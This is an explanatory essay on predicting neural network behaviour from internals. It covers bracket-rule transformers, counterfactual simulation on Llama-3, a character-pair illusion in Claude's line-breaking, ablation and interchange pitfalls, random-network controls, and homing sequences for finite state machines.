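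The probability of the answer still affected o1's accuracy, which rose on the cipher task from 47 percent for the least probable answers to 92 percent for the most probable. The model scored about as well on rare task variants as on common ones, but a gap reappeared on harder versions of the tasks. For instance, when all the words in a list began with the letter i, o1 sorted them into alphabetical order more reliably than into reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letter of each word than from the first, although its scores were almost identical, at 99.9 and 100 percent.

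McCoy and colleagues did not retest the effect of the input's probability. The preview version of o1 dates from September 2024, so we can't infer from these figures how large the effects are in current models. If a newer model gets nearly every item right, its accuracy won't show the effects either, and a tester would need to use harder items or count the tokens the model uses on each one.

### Two rules for brackets

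If two networks share a training objective and general design, knowing these doesn't help tell the networks apart. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) studied such networks in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets, using only strings on which two different rules gave the same answer. Under the counting rule, a network accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, the brackets must also pair up properly.

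| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | Accept | Accept | Training |
|)) | Reject | Reject | Training |
|)( | Accept | Reject | New test only |

All 270 networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on strings of the familiar kinds, but their behavior varied widely on 1,000 new strings for which the counting and nesting rules give different answers. Sixty-six networks accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90 percent, so they roughly followed the nesting rule, though only three rejected them all. Another 18 followed an unintended rule, accepting a string if it began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the strings they should reject.

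No one-layer network learned the nesting rule, which fits the argument that checking for nesting by counting takes two layers. Networks with two or three layers could learn either rule. Even those with the same settings sometimes learned different rules because they started from different random weights or saw the training strings in a different order, so their general design was not enough to predict which rule they would follow.

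Li and colleagues looked for a sign of the rule in the attention heads, using only familiar strings. In the string `()))`, the number of opening brackets minus closing brackets is 1, 0, −1 and −2 after successive symbols. The third and fourth positions violate the nesting rule because the count is negative there. If a head consistently gives such positions more weight than the others, or consistently less, its attention reflects the nested structure. They called a head hierarchical if it separated the two kinds of position in at least 80 percent of the strings that contained both.

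The prediction was that a network with a hierarchical head would follow the nesting rule on the new strings. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head followed the rule on more than half of the new strings. About a third of the networks that followed the rule had no such head, so the head's absence was weaker evidence of how a network would behave than its presence.

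The researchers also compared this sign with a forecast based only on the number of layers, the number of heads and the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), all of which were chosen before training. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

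| Forecast based on | New networks with familiar settings | New networks with new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Other attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When the rule learned by similar networks was already known, the training settings gave a better forecast than looking inside a new network. The attention patterns became useful when the settings were new and earlier networks were no longer a guide.

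In a second task, networks turned English statements into questions. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main verb's auxiliary to the front gives the right question. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", only moving the main verb's auxiliary works. Li and colleagues searched 79 networks that had learned the familiar sentences perfectly for heads that picked out the main auxiliary just before the question began. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76 percent favoured the correct rule on new sentences.

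This gain is smaller than it seems. The reported figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks favoured the correct rule, so predicting that rule for every network would have been right for 67 percent of them. Predicting from the heads would have been right for about 57, or 72 percent.

To test whether the heads helped produce the rules, the researchers neutralised (ablated) every head in the bracket networks by forcing it to weight all earlier positions equally. Accuracy on familiar strings fell by only 0.6 percent on average, but behaviour on the new strings often changed a lot. Some hierarchical heads always favour the positions that violate the nesting rule, and networks with these heads followed the rule less often after ablation. Others, which the researchers call sign-matching heads, favour violations only when the string ends on one. Networks with these heads followed the rule more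 often after ablation, even though the heads' original pattern had predicted that the networks would follow it.

That surprising result holds when heads are sorted by whether they show the sign-matching pattern on the new strings. When Li and colleagues instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had done to make the forecast, ablation tended to make both types of network follow the nesting rule less. A quarter of the heads that matched signs on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on new ones, so the heads that suppressed the rule are not quite the same group as the heads used to predict whether networks would follow it. In the question task, neutralising the relevant heads changed the networks' use of the rule by less than one percentage point on average.

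These forecasts also rely on a population of networks whose behaviour on new inputs is already known. Li and colleagues could guess from a single network that networks with a head tracking nested structure would follow the nesting rule, but they needed many networks to find out how often the guess was right. Developers of a large language model don't have hundreds of comparable models to check, and they rarely know in advance which two rules a model might have learned.

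### Predicting whether an answer is right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) studied a single model, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their methods use the model's activations while it processes a test input to predict whether its answer to that input is correct. They don't predict the answer itself or how the model will behave on an input it hasn't yet received.

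Their main method, counterfactual simulation, can be illustrated with the sentence "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Researchers had already proposed a mechanism for this task, with an intermediate variable that records whether the answer is the first or second name.

1. On familiar sentences, the researchers look for the part of the activations that holds this variable, and check it by swapping values between runs, as in the XOR networks.
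2. They run the model on the test sentence and record the same part of its activations.
3. They copy these activations into runs on other sentences that the model has already completed correctly. If the test sentence calls for its first name, each of the others should now end with its own first name.
4. The more often this happens, the more likely the method considers the model's answer to the test sentence to be correct.

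For example, if 18 of 20 sentences switch as expected, the test sentence scores 0.9. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the variable properly for the test sentence, perhaps because it is in another language.

The method that takes less compute, value probing, trains a simple classifier on the same part of the activations. The classifier learns to distinguish "first name" from "second name" in familiar sentences, and its confidence on a test sentence serves as the score. The score is low when the activations lie between the two values or far from both.

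Huang and colleagues tested both methods on five tasks. Besides the name task, the model had to judge whether an item's price fell between two limits, recall facts about things such as cities, answer multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark, and follow an instruction to withhold what it knew about Harry Potter. The researchers then changed details that should not affect the right answer, such as the currency or the wording.

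They compared their methods with the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its answer) and with probes trained on other activations to recognise correct answers. On the changed inputs, counterfactual simulation raised the average AUROC (the chance that a correct answer scores higher than a wrong one) by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. It did best on eight of the ten changes. The gains varied a lot from task to task, as five of the changes show.

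| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Prices, another currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Facts, different examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple choice, distracting text added | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Withholding knowledge, new wording | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

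The method worked best where researchers understood the mechanism best. For multiple-choice questions on law and algebra, they knew only how the model handles the format, and on familiar questions the model's confidence predicted better than the method did (0.81 against 0.79). On familiar prices, a probe at the end of the prompt also beat counterfactual simulation (0.96 against 0.91). Knowing the mechanism may add little when the inputs resemble those used to develop the method.

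These scores come from test sets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but the model got 91 percent of the price questions right even after the currency changed. Suppose a warning catches 80 percent of wrong answers and wrongly flags 20 percent of right ones. If half of all answers are wrong, 80 percent of flagged answers are wrong. If 9 percent of all answers are wrong, only about 28 percent of flagged answers are. The AUROC is the same in both cases, but in the second, someone who checks every flagged answer will find that most are right.

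### Whether a predictor has to be a cause

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses to reach its answer can reliably predict how well it will do. Many parts of the model's activations helped identify correct answers on familiar inputs. Few still did on new inputs, and those were largely the parts that affect the answer. Li and colleagues found features that predict the rule a network follows without causing it to follow that rule, and some that worked against the rule.

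The two results are compatible because the studies predict different things. Huang and colleagues ask whether one model is carrying out a known mechanism on a particular input. A feature that plays no part in that mechanism can easily stop correlating with the model's output when the input changes. Li and colleagues ask which rule a network has learned. An attention head can indicate the rule even if the network doesn't use the head to apply it, as long as the training that produces the rule also tends to produce the head.

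Li and colleagues give the example of red hair, which genetic studies link to how people respond to painkillers. A doctor could use hair colour to predict a patient's response without believing that the hair causes it, but the prediction would fail for someone who dyed their hair. The bracket networks had a milder version of this problem. The AUROC for hierarchical heads fell from 0.85 to 0.73 when the training settings were new, probably because the connection between the heads and the rule depends partly on those settings.

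Huang and colleagues found that some activations in early layers strongly affected the model's answer but were little help in predicting whether it would be correct. They suggest that the model computes these early values easily whether it goes on to succeed or fail. Similarly, an adder might always read its digits correctly but sometimes drop a carry. Every answer depends on those digits, but checking them won't reveal which answers are wrong.

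*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It concludes that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards, and that studying attention patterns meets none of them. The bracket experiment suggests that the second conclusion is too harsh about prediction, since attention patterns did predict behaviour on strings the researchers had set aside. But it supports the doubts about reproducibility, because a quarter of the sign-matching heads behaved differently when the strings changed.

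### An illusion made with two characters

A good account of a mechanism can also help researchers design inputs on which the mechanism should fail. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. A person can do this easily by looking at the page, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens and isn't told how many characters each contains.

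When Gurnee and colleagues wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, a language model predicted the line breaks correctly by the third line. They found that the model counts the characters since the last line break and estimates the line width from earlier lines. Certain attention heads compare the two to calculate how much room is left. If the next word is too long for the space, the model breaks the line.

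The researchers first found a single head that makes this comparison and correctly predicted that there had to be others. The later version of the paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), explains why one head isn't enough. The head responds much the same whether 5 or 17 characters remain, so the model needs heads sensitive to different distances.

To count the characters in a line, some attention heads find where the line began, normally by attending to the previous line break. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads in a wider range of text and found that in diffs, which are records of changes to computer code, the heads sometimes attended to the characters @@ instead. Diffs use @@ as a marker, and it can make sense to start counting there. The researchers therefore expected that @@ in ordinary prose would draw the heads' attention and disrupt the count. When they inserted it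 into a passage without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to both the @@ and the line break, and the model no longer predicted a line break as it usually did.

Not every meaningless pair of characters has this effect. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 pairs in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately from its original 0.79, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. The paper names seven pairs that disrupted the prediction substantially, including @@, >> and ||, and most of the seven look like code. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt the prediction more.

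A further test favours the counting explanation over another possible one. Code-like symbols might make the model treat the passage as code, where lines don't break at a fixed width, and the heads' attention could shift as a side effect. In the test, the researchers asked the model to compare the lengths of two pieces of text directly, and @@ affected its answer there too. If the text after the @@ was longer than the alternative, the model picked the alternative as the shorter one, as expected if it starts counting at the @@. Treating the passage as code would not explain why the answer depended on how much text followed the symbol.

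A random search could also have found the illusion. Seven of the 180 pairs were disruptive, so trying pairs in random order would turn one up after about 23 attempts on average. Because the researchers knew the mechanism, they could choose a disruptive pair without searching and explain why it should work. That advantage would be much larger for a failure that required a particular sequence of twenty characters.

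### Reading the inside or running more samples

Anyone who can look inside a network can usually also run it, so a forecast from internals should be compared with trying more inputs. In the bracket experiment, trying them would have been easier. Given five new strings, a network that always follows the counting rule accepts all of them, while one that follows the nesting rule 90 percent of the time has a 99 percent chance of rejecting at least three. Five short runs would separate the two kinds of network better than any of the forecasts did. Li and colleagues deliberately left out the new strings to show that internals contain information about how a network handles them. In practice, their approach is useful only when nobody knows which new inputs to try.

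Counterfactual simulation that copies activations into 20 other sentences takes about 20 times as much computation as producing the answer once. The same computation could be used to ask the model the question in 20 different wordings and check whether its answers agree. Huang and colleagues didn't include a method of this kind in their comparisons, so their results don't show whether using knowledge of the mechanism is the best use of the extra computation.

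Finding rare failures by random sampling takes many inputs. If a model fails on one input in a million, a tester who tries a million random inputs still has a 37 percent chance of seeing no failure. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the tester needs about three million.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center compared two approaches to estimating these probabilities in small transformers. In the first, they fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal values and extrapolated to cases too rare to observe. In the second, importance sampling, they searched for inputs that made the rare output more likely, then corrected for the overrepresentation of those inputs. Both approaches did better than ordinary random sampling, but importance sampling did better than extrapolation.

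Knowing a network's mechanism can also help prove claims about its accuracy, which sampling can't do. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and running the network on all of them gives its exact accuracy. If the network works by attending most to the largest number and copying it, a proof can instead be based on how strongly it attends to one number compared with another. There are only 64² = 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers, so this can take far less computation.

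A proof that makes this saving guarantees a lower accuracy than the network really has. The network doesn't follow the simple algorithm exactly, and the proof has to assume that all the small deviations combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more accurate accounts of the mechanism led to guarantees closer to the true accuracy. The researchers expect accumulated small deviations to be a major obstacle in larger networks.

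The Alignment Research Center has since asked whether an explanation of a network can be used to estimate its average behaviour at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. In *AlgZoo* (2026), it released tiny networks to test this, each with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that its researchers believed they more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They had put substantial effort into another with 432 and still could not fully explain it, although anyone can estimate its accuracy in moments by running it on random inputs.

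## Testing an architecture by changing its parts

Two architectures can give the same output for every ordinary input but different outputs when someone changes a part, as the two damaged adders did. Before changing a part, the tester should write down which outputs will change, how, and which will stay the same. Predicting only that 47 + 38 will come out wrong is easy, because almost any damage makes a device worse, and even unplugging the adders stops them both. It is much harder to guess by luck that a jammed carry store will change the answer to 75 but leave 41 + 36 at 77.

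### Double dissociation

Neuropsychologists can't choose which part of a person's brain to damage, so they compare patients with different injuries. If a patient fails one task and does another normally, the first task may simply be harder. A second patient with the opposite pattern makes that explanation unlikely, and the two patients together show a double dissociation.

The patients H.M. and K.F. are a well-known example of opposite memory impairments. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both of H.M.'s temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards H.M. could still repeat a short string of digits, but he could hardly form lasting memories of new facts and events. K.F., whom Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described in 1969, had injured the left side of his brain in a motorcycle accident. He could reliably repeat only one or two spoken digits, but his long-term learning was normal.

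K.F. was also a problem for a leading theory of the time, in which information had to pass through a short-term store to reach long-term memory. If his short-term store was badly damaged and was the only route to long-term memory, he should have learned poorly. Defenders could reply that he remembered digits better when he read them than when he heard them, so he may have lost only a store for speech. That reply keeps the short-term store as the route to long-term memory but divides it into at least two parts, a new claim that needs its own test.

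Critics object that damage to a single system can also produce a double dissociation. Suppose a carrying device reads its carry store only in the tens column and displays only the last two digits of each sum. The store sticks at 0 in one copy of the device and at 1 in another.

| Fault | The 4,500 sums with a carry from the units | The 5,500 sums without one |
|---|---|---|
| Carry store sticks at 0 | All wrong | All right |
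| Carry store sticks at 1 | All right | All wrong |

The same part is faulty in both copies, though someone who saw only this table might conclude that the device has one module for sums with a carry and another for sums without. The wrong answers are a better clue. In these, the tens digit is always one too low for the first copy (75 for 47 + 38) and one too high for the second (87 for 41 + 36).

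In 1995, David Plaut damaged a neural network that read written words by way of their meaning and had no separate modules for concrete and abstract words. Damage to one set of connections impaired the reading of abstract words more, while severe damage to another set impaired the reading of concrete words more. The two sets had different functions, but neither was dedicated to one kind of word.

Max Coltheart and the philosopher Martin Davies answered a related criticism in 2003 by pointing out that no data logically guarantee a theory in any science. H.M. and K.F. remain good evidence that the two memory tasks depend on the brain in different ways. But to conclude that each task has its own module, a researcher also has to show that a plausible single system would not break down in the same two ways.

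### Removing transistors

Neuroscientists rarely know the true design of what they study, so they can't easily check whether their methods recover it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried those methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely and that was used in the Apple I and the Atari video game system. They simulated all 3,510 of its transistors while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

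They then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still appeared. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 mattered for some games but not others. A few of these were essential to only one game, which might suggest that some transistors are specific to Donkey Kong and others to Space Invaders.

Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The games are programs in memory, and the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that any program can use. A transistor might matter only to Donkey Kong because the other two games don't use a certain operation while starting up. If so, disabling that transistor should also stop a fourth game that uses the operation, but the game would still run if the transistor were specific to Donkey Kong.

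Their other methods had similar problems. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the chip's known design shows that they have no direct role in setting it. A statistical analysis of which regions influence which others correctly detected that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of the chip's arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

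A neuroscientist can object to the comparison because most animals don't depend on single neurons as the chip depends on single transistors, and researchers usually study damage to whole brain regions. Jonas and Kording accept that removing larger pieces, such as the separate graphics chip, might reveal a rough division of labour, but they reply that knowing where a function is located is only a first step towards knowing how the system performs it.

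A better objection is that starting up a whole game is a poor test because it uses so many operations at once. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They say removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation, but that it is extremely hard to find a task that isolates one operation in a brain. They also think the right structure would be fairly easy to test if someone could guess it. For example, an engineer who suspects that certain transistors form the carry circuit of an adder can predict which sums will go wrong without them, and by how much. The experiment with the games tested no such prediction.

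### Ablation and interchange

Researchers can intervene on an artificial neural network more precisely than on a brain. Ablation removes or neutralises a part, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average value. An interchange intervention copies an internal value from one run of the network into another, as Méloux and colleagues did in the XOR networks.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of copying one component's activations from a language model's run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into its run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component seems to matter for recalling the location. Ablating the component might only have shown that the model no longer answers "Rome", which many kinds of damage could cause.

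Interchange can also distinguish between explanations that ablation can't. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example with an input X that is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit to zero leaves the output unchanged, because the other still carries the input. Someone who ablates one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters.

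Researchers looking for a circuit often ablate everything outside it instead. In this network, A alone, B alone, and the two together all pass that test. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are equally small. Copying a unit's value from a run with X = 1 into a run with X = 0 does distinguish the three explanations.

| Explanation | Predicted output when A is 1 and X is 0 | Predicted output when B is 1 and X is 0 |
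|---|---|---|
| Only A affects the output | 1 | 0 |
| Only B affects the output | 0 | 1 |
| Either unit can turn the output on | 1 | 1 |

The real output is 1 in both cases, so only the third explanation fits. The test was easy because we knew where to intervene. In a large network, a backup pathway may operate only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it.

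### Switching on a dormant pathway

An interchange can also produce the predicted output for the wrong reason. Networks tend to spread information over several units, so researchers often look for a variable in a direction, which is a weighted combination of many units. Copying along a direction changes only that combination.

Makelov and colleagues show what can go wrong in such tests, using a network whose output equals its input. Of its three hidden units, the first and third copy the input, and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the first unit has no connection to the output.

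| Run | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with unit 3 copied from input 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, with the sum of units 1 and 2 copied from input 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, the sum of the first two units has to rise from 1 to 5, so the method adds 2 to each. The change in the disconnected first unit switches on the second, which is inactive in every normal run. The output becomes 5, as it does when the experimenter copies the third unit, although neither of the first two units normally carries the input to the output.

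They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, on the name task that Huang and colleagues also used, where the right answer is "Mary" rather than "John". They searched for a direction that seemed to record which name came first. One search covered a middle layer that an earlier analysis had found to contribute little to this task, and another covered the model's main stream, the running total of all the layers' outputs. They measured how much each interchange reduced the right name's advantage over the wrong one. A reduction of 100 percent makes the names equally likely, and a larger one makes the wrong name more likely.

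| Values copied | Middle layer | Main stream |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same, without the direction's disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

The model normally gives the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one, and a 46.7 percent reduction in the logarithm of that ratio would lower it to about 6.5 times. But in the middle layer, removing the part of the direction that can't influence the output eliminates most of the effect, and copying the whole layer slightly increases the ratio. In the main stream, all three interchanges have similar effects, as they should if the direction carries the information in normal runs.

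When Makelov and colleagues replaced the middle layer's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. They also think dormant pathways explain why a method for editing facts in a model works in layers that don't seem to store those facts.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of the search method, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary along disconnected directions, and that this is a fact about the network rather than an error. They also apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which really carries the input. Part of its direction counts as disconnected, because raising unit 3 by 2 and lowering unit 2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged. They calculate that, without that part, the interchange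 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 percent of its effect remains.

That figure depends on how the remaining part is scaled. Makelov and colleagues define an interchange using a direction of length 1, and the remaining part is shorter. Rescaling it removes the loss in this network, although Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss even larger. The hidden units become 1, 1.6 and 1.8, and the output is 5. Rescaling also restores the full effect of the dormant direction, because the output depends on only one combination of the units. The test therefore can't tell the two directions apart in the toy network, so the dispute has to be settled on GPT-2.

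Wu and colleagues object that the interchanges in the middle layer changed the model's answer at most 4.2 percent of the time, while they report about 85 percent in their own work on another model. They see the low figure as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues consider halving the model's preference a large effect for one component, because several components usually share a job and three like this one would together change the answer.

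The middle layer could also contain two real signals that normally cancel out. Changing one of them would then reveal something about the network. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this happens in every layer where such a direction exists. The whole-layer result matters most for predicting what the model does when nobody interferes, and it gives no sign that the layer helps the model choose the name.

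### Running the same analysis on an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed to track the photographs. The analysis tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look significant by chance.

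*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a similar check for neural networks. Researchers give a network of the same design random weights, so that it has learned nothing, and run their whole analysis on it. If they repeat this with B random networks and k of them score at least as well as the trained one, the probability of such a result by chance is estimated as

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

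With 20 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 is enough to reach the usual 5 percent threshold.

The paper applies this check to BERT, an older language model from Google. Simple classifiers trained on BERT's activations distinguished positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance at every layer, but no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies. For recognising parts of speech, only the middle layers significantly outperformed the randomised copies. Random layers can do well because the words in a review reveal a lot about it, and some of that information survives a series of random calculations. Comparing a layer only with chance therefore gives the network credit for information that was already in its input.

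These experiments used classifiers, which only read activations, but interventions need the same check. Makelov and colleagues' result with random weights is one reason, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a proof that methods for matching algorithms to networks can in general find explanations even in random networks. Researchers can check a large model without retraining it by randomising one layer or shuffling the labels. An explanation that passes has done better than a random network, but rival explanations may also pass, like those that Méloux and colleagues counted.

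### Structure that shows up in learning

Training is also an intervention, and it can separate systems that behave identically beforehand. Suppose again that a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, and that its output is six times its input. Training by gradient descent adjusts each number in proportion to its influence on the error. The influence of a is proportional to b, and the influence of b is proportional to a, so a small training step changes the product ab in proportion to

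a² + b².

The sum of the squares of the two numbers is 13 if they are 2 and 3, and 37 if they are 1 and 6. If both models now have to learn to multiply by seven, the model with 1 and 6 starts learning almost three times as fast.

*Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) develops this idea for recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another. In the paper's simplest case, four lists of numbers define all the connections: m for the input, z for the output, and u and v for the feedback. Four overlaps between these lists determine how the network responds to any input. Six other quantities (the lengths of the four lists as vectors and two further overlaps) don't affect the response but do affect how training changes it.

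Two networks were built with the same four overlaps but different values for some of the other six quantities. Their outputs were identical, even when noise disturbed the inputs, but diverged once both networks began training on the same task. One network's error stopped falling for a while and the other's didn't, and a theory using all ten quantities accurately predicted both.

Ger and Barak also describe the networks' internal activity as indistinguishable, but that is only partly true. According to their equations, each unit's activity mixes its values in m and u, so a recording of every unit would reveal the length of u, one of the quantities that differed. The lengths of v and z and the overlap between them do not show up in any unit's present activity, but the theory shows that they also affect learning, so knowing them helps predict later learning.

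The evidence comes from simulated networks with very simple feedback and a known learning rule. Ger and Barak suggest experiments on animals, but nobody can yet assume that a brain learns by gradient descent. If two animals with the same behaviour learn a new task at different speeds, the cause may be their connections, but it may also be their learning rules or motivation.

### A checklist for a fair test

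1. Before intervening, write down which outputs should change, what they should become and which should stay the same. Do the same for at least one rival architecture.
2. Choose a task that isolates the operation in question, such as adding one column of digits rather than starting up a game.
3. Check that the part's value varies with the relevant information in normal runs, and that changing this value alone affects the output.
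4. Copy in values from real runs, then check whether they leave any other part in a state it never normally enters.
5. Change parts together as well as one at a time, because one may take over from another.
6. If copying along a direction works, remove its disconnected part and try again. Then copy the whole component.
7. Run the same search on at least 20 networks with random weights, or use another control that removes the proposed mechanism.
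8. Repeat the test on new kinds of input, since Li and colleagues found that ablations with little effect on familiar strings often mattered on new ones.
9. Report every intervention tried and every explanation that passed.

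## Forecasting when the internal state cannot be observed

A tester can know a device's architecture exactly and still predict its next output wrongly because its internal state is unknown. The faulty adder, for example, may have an old 1 in its carry store. The tester can check by entering 00 + 00, and the device shows 1 if a 1 was left over and 0 if not. The store then holds 0 in either case, so the tester can predict every later answer by keeping track of the sums. In some other systems, the state stays unknown for much longer, even to someone who chooses the inputs and records every output.

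### Moore's four-state machine

The other result in Moore's 1956 paper concerns a machine whose design the experimenter knows. It has four states and accepts 0 or 1 as input. Its output depends only on its present state, so the experimenter sees one output before entering any input.

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
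| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An experimenter who has narrowed the starting state down to two can always find out which it was. Only state 4 outputs 1 at the start. An input of 0 separates state 2 from states 1 and 3, because the machine outputs 0 again if it started in state 2 and 1 if it started in either of the others. An input of 1 separates state 1 from state 3, because the machine then outputs 0 if it started in state 1 and 1 if it started in state 3.

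But no single experiment is sure to identify the starting state among all four. Suppose the machine first shows 0, so it is in state 1, 2 or 3. If the experimenter enters 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4. If the experimenter enters 1, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3. Once two starting states have led to the same state, all later outputs are the same, so no further input can distinguish them. The experimenter can sometimes identify the starting state, since a machine that shows 0, receives a 1 and then shows 1 must have started in state 3. But no experiment can show that a machine started in state 1.

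Forecasting only requires the present state, and a single input of 0 reveals that every time.

| Outputs before and after an input of 0 | Possible starting states | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| 0, then 1 | 1 or 3 | 4 |
| 0, then 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, then 0 | 4 | 2 |

From then on, the experimenter can work out every output in advance. A single input of 1 would also work. The input merges the possible starting states, which destroys evidence about the machine's past but also means that the differences between those states no longer affect what it will do. The lost evidence matters to someone investigating why the machine failed last night, but not to someone planning tomorrow's inputs.

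Calude and colleagues mention that Moore's result has inspired a discrete model of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which nobody can measure both a particle's position and its momentum exactly. Similarly, learning one fact about the machine's starting state can make another impossible to learn. The analogy is limited, because a second copy of the machine in the same state would remove the problem. The experimenter could enter 0 in one copy and 1 in the other, and the two results together would always identify the starting state. On the standard reading of quantum mechanics, extra copies of a particle don't help, because the particle has no exact position and momentum to discover.

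### Homing experiments

A homing experiment identifies the state a machine ends up in. Saranakomana proves that one exists for every deterministic finite state machine with no equivalent states. Telling equivalent states apart wouldn't improve forecasts, since they lead to the same outputs.

The proof also gives an upper bound on how long the experiment has to be. Take a machine with N states, and group together the states that respond identically to every sequence of k inputs. For any k up to N − 1, there are at least k + 1 groups. Suppose m states are still possible. If all m were in one group, the other k groups would need at least one state each, so the machine would have at least m + k states. With k = N − m + 1, that would be N + 1 states, which is impossible. Some sequence of that length therefore produces different responses from at least two of the candidates, and running it eliminates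 at least one.

With all N states possible, one input is enough to eliminate a candidate. With N − 1 left it may take two inputs, and with two left it may take N − 1. The total is at most

1 + 2 + … + (N − 1) = N(N − 1)/2.

This assumes that the experimenter chooses each sequence after seeing the previous outputs. If the whole sequence has to be fixed in advance, Saranakomana's proof gives a limit of (N − 1)². For four states, the limit is six inputs in the first case and nine in the second, though Moore's machine needs only one. Anatoly Karatsuba proved in 1957 that some machines need nearly N²/2 inputs.

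A synchronizing sequence leaves the machine in the same known state wherever it started, so the final state can be predicted without looking at the outputs. The shortest such sequence for Moore's machine has six inputs. For example, 010001 always leaves it in state 3. Some machines have no synchronizing sequence. Saranakomana describes a four-state machine whose final state can be determined from the outputs it produces in response to the inputs 0101, but no input sequence determines the final state without the outputs.

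*Shortest Synchronizing Words on Product Automata* (Fernau and Rystsov, 2026) discusses how long synchronizing sequences have to be. The Černý conjecture, which is still unproved, is that (N − 1)² inputs are always enough for a machine with N states if any sequence works. For a machine with two possible inputs and randomly chosen transitions, the length of the shortest sequence typically grows roughly as the square root of N. A random machine with a million states might therefore need on the order of a thousand inputs, and the same sequence would also serve as a homing experiment. An engineered machine can be far from random, however. Finding the shortest sequence of either kind is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large machine.

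Engineers use homing and synchronizing sequences to bring a system to a known state before they test it. In an ordinary deterministic machine, an observer who knows the state can't lose track of it afterwards. But in *Studying homing and synchronizing sequences for Timed Finite State Machines*, Vinarskii, Ruszil and colleagues (2025) found that if a machine's outputs arrive after a delay, extending a homing sequence can stop it from working.

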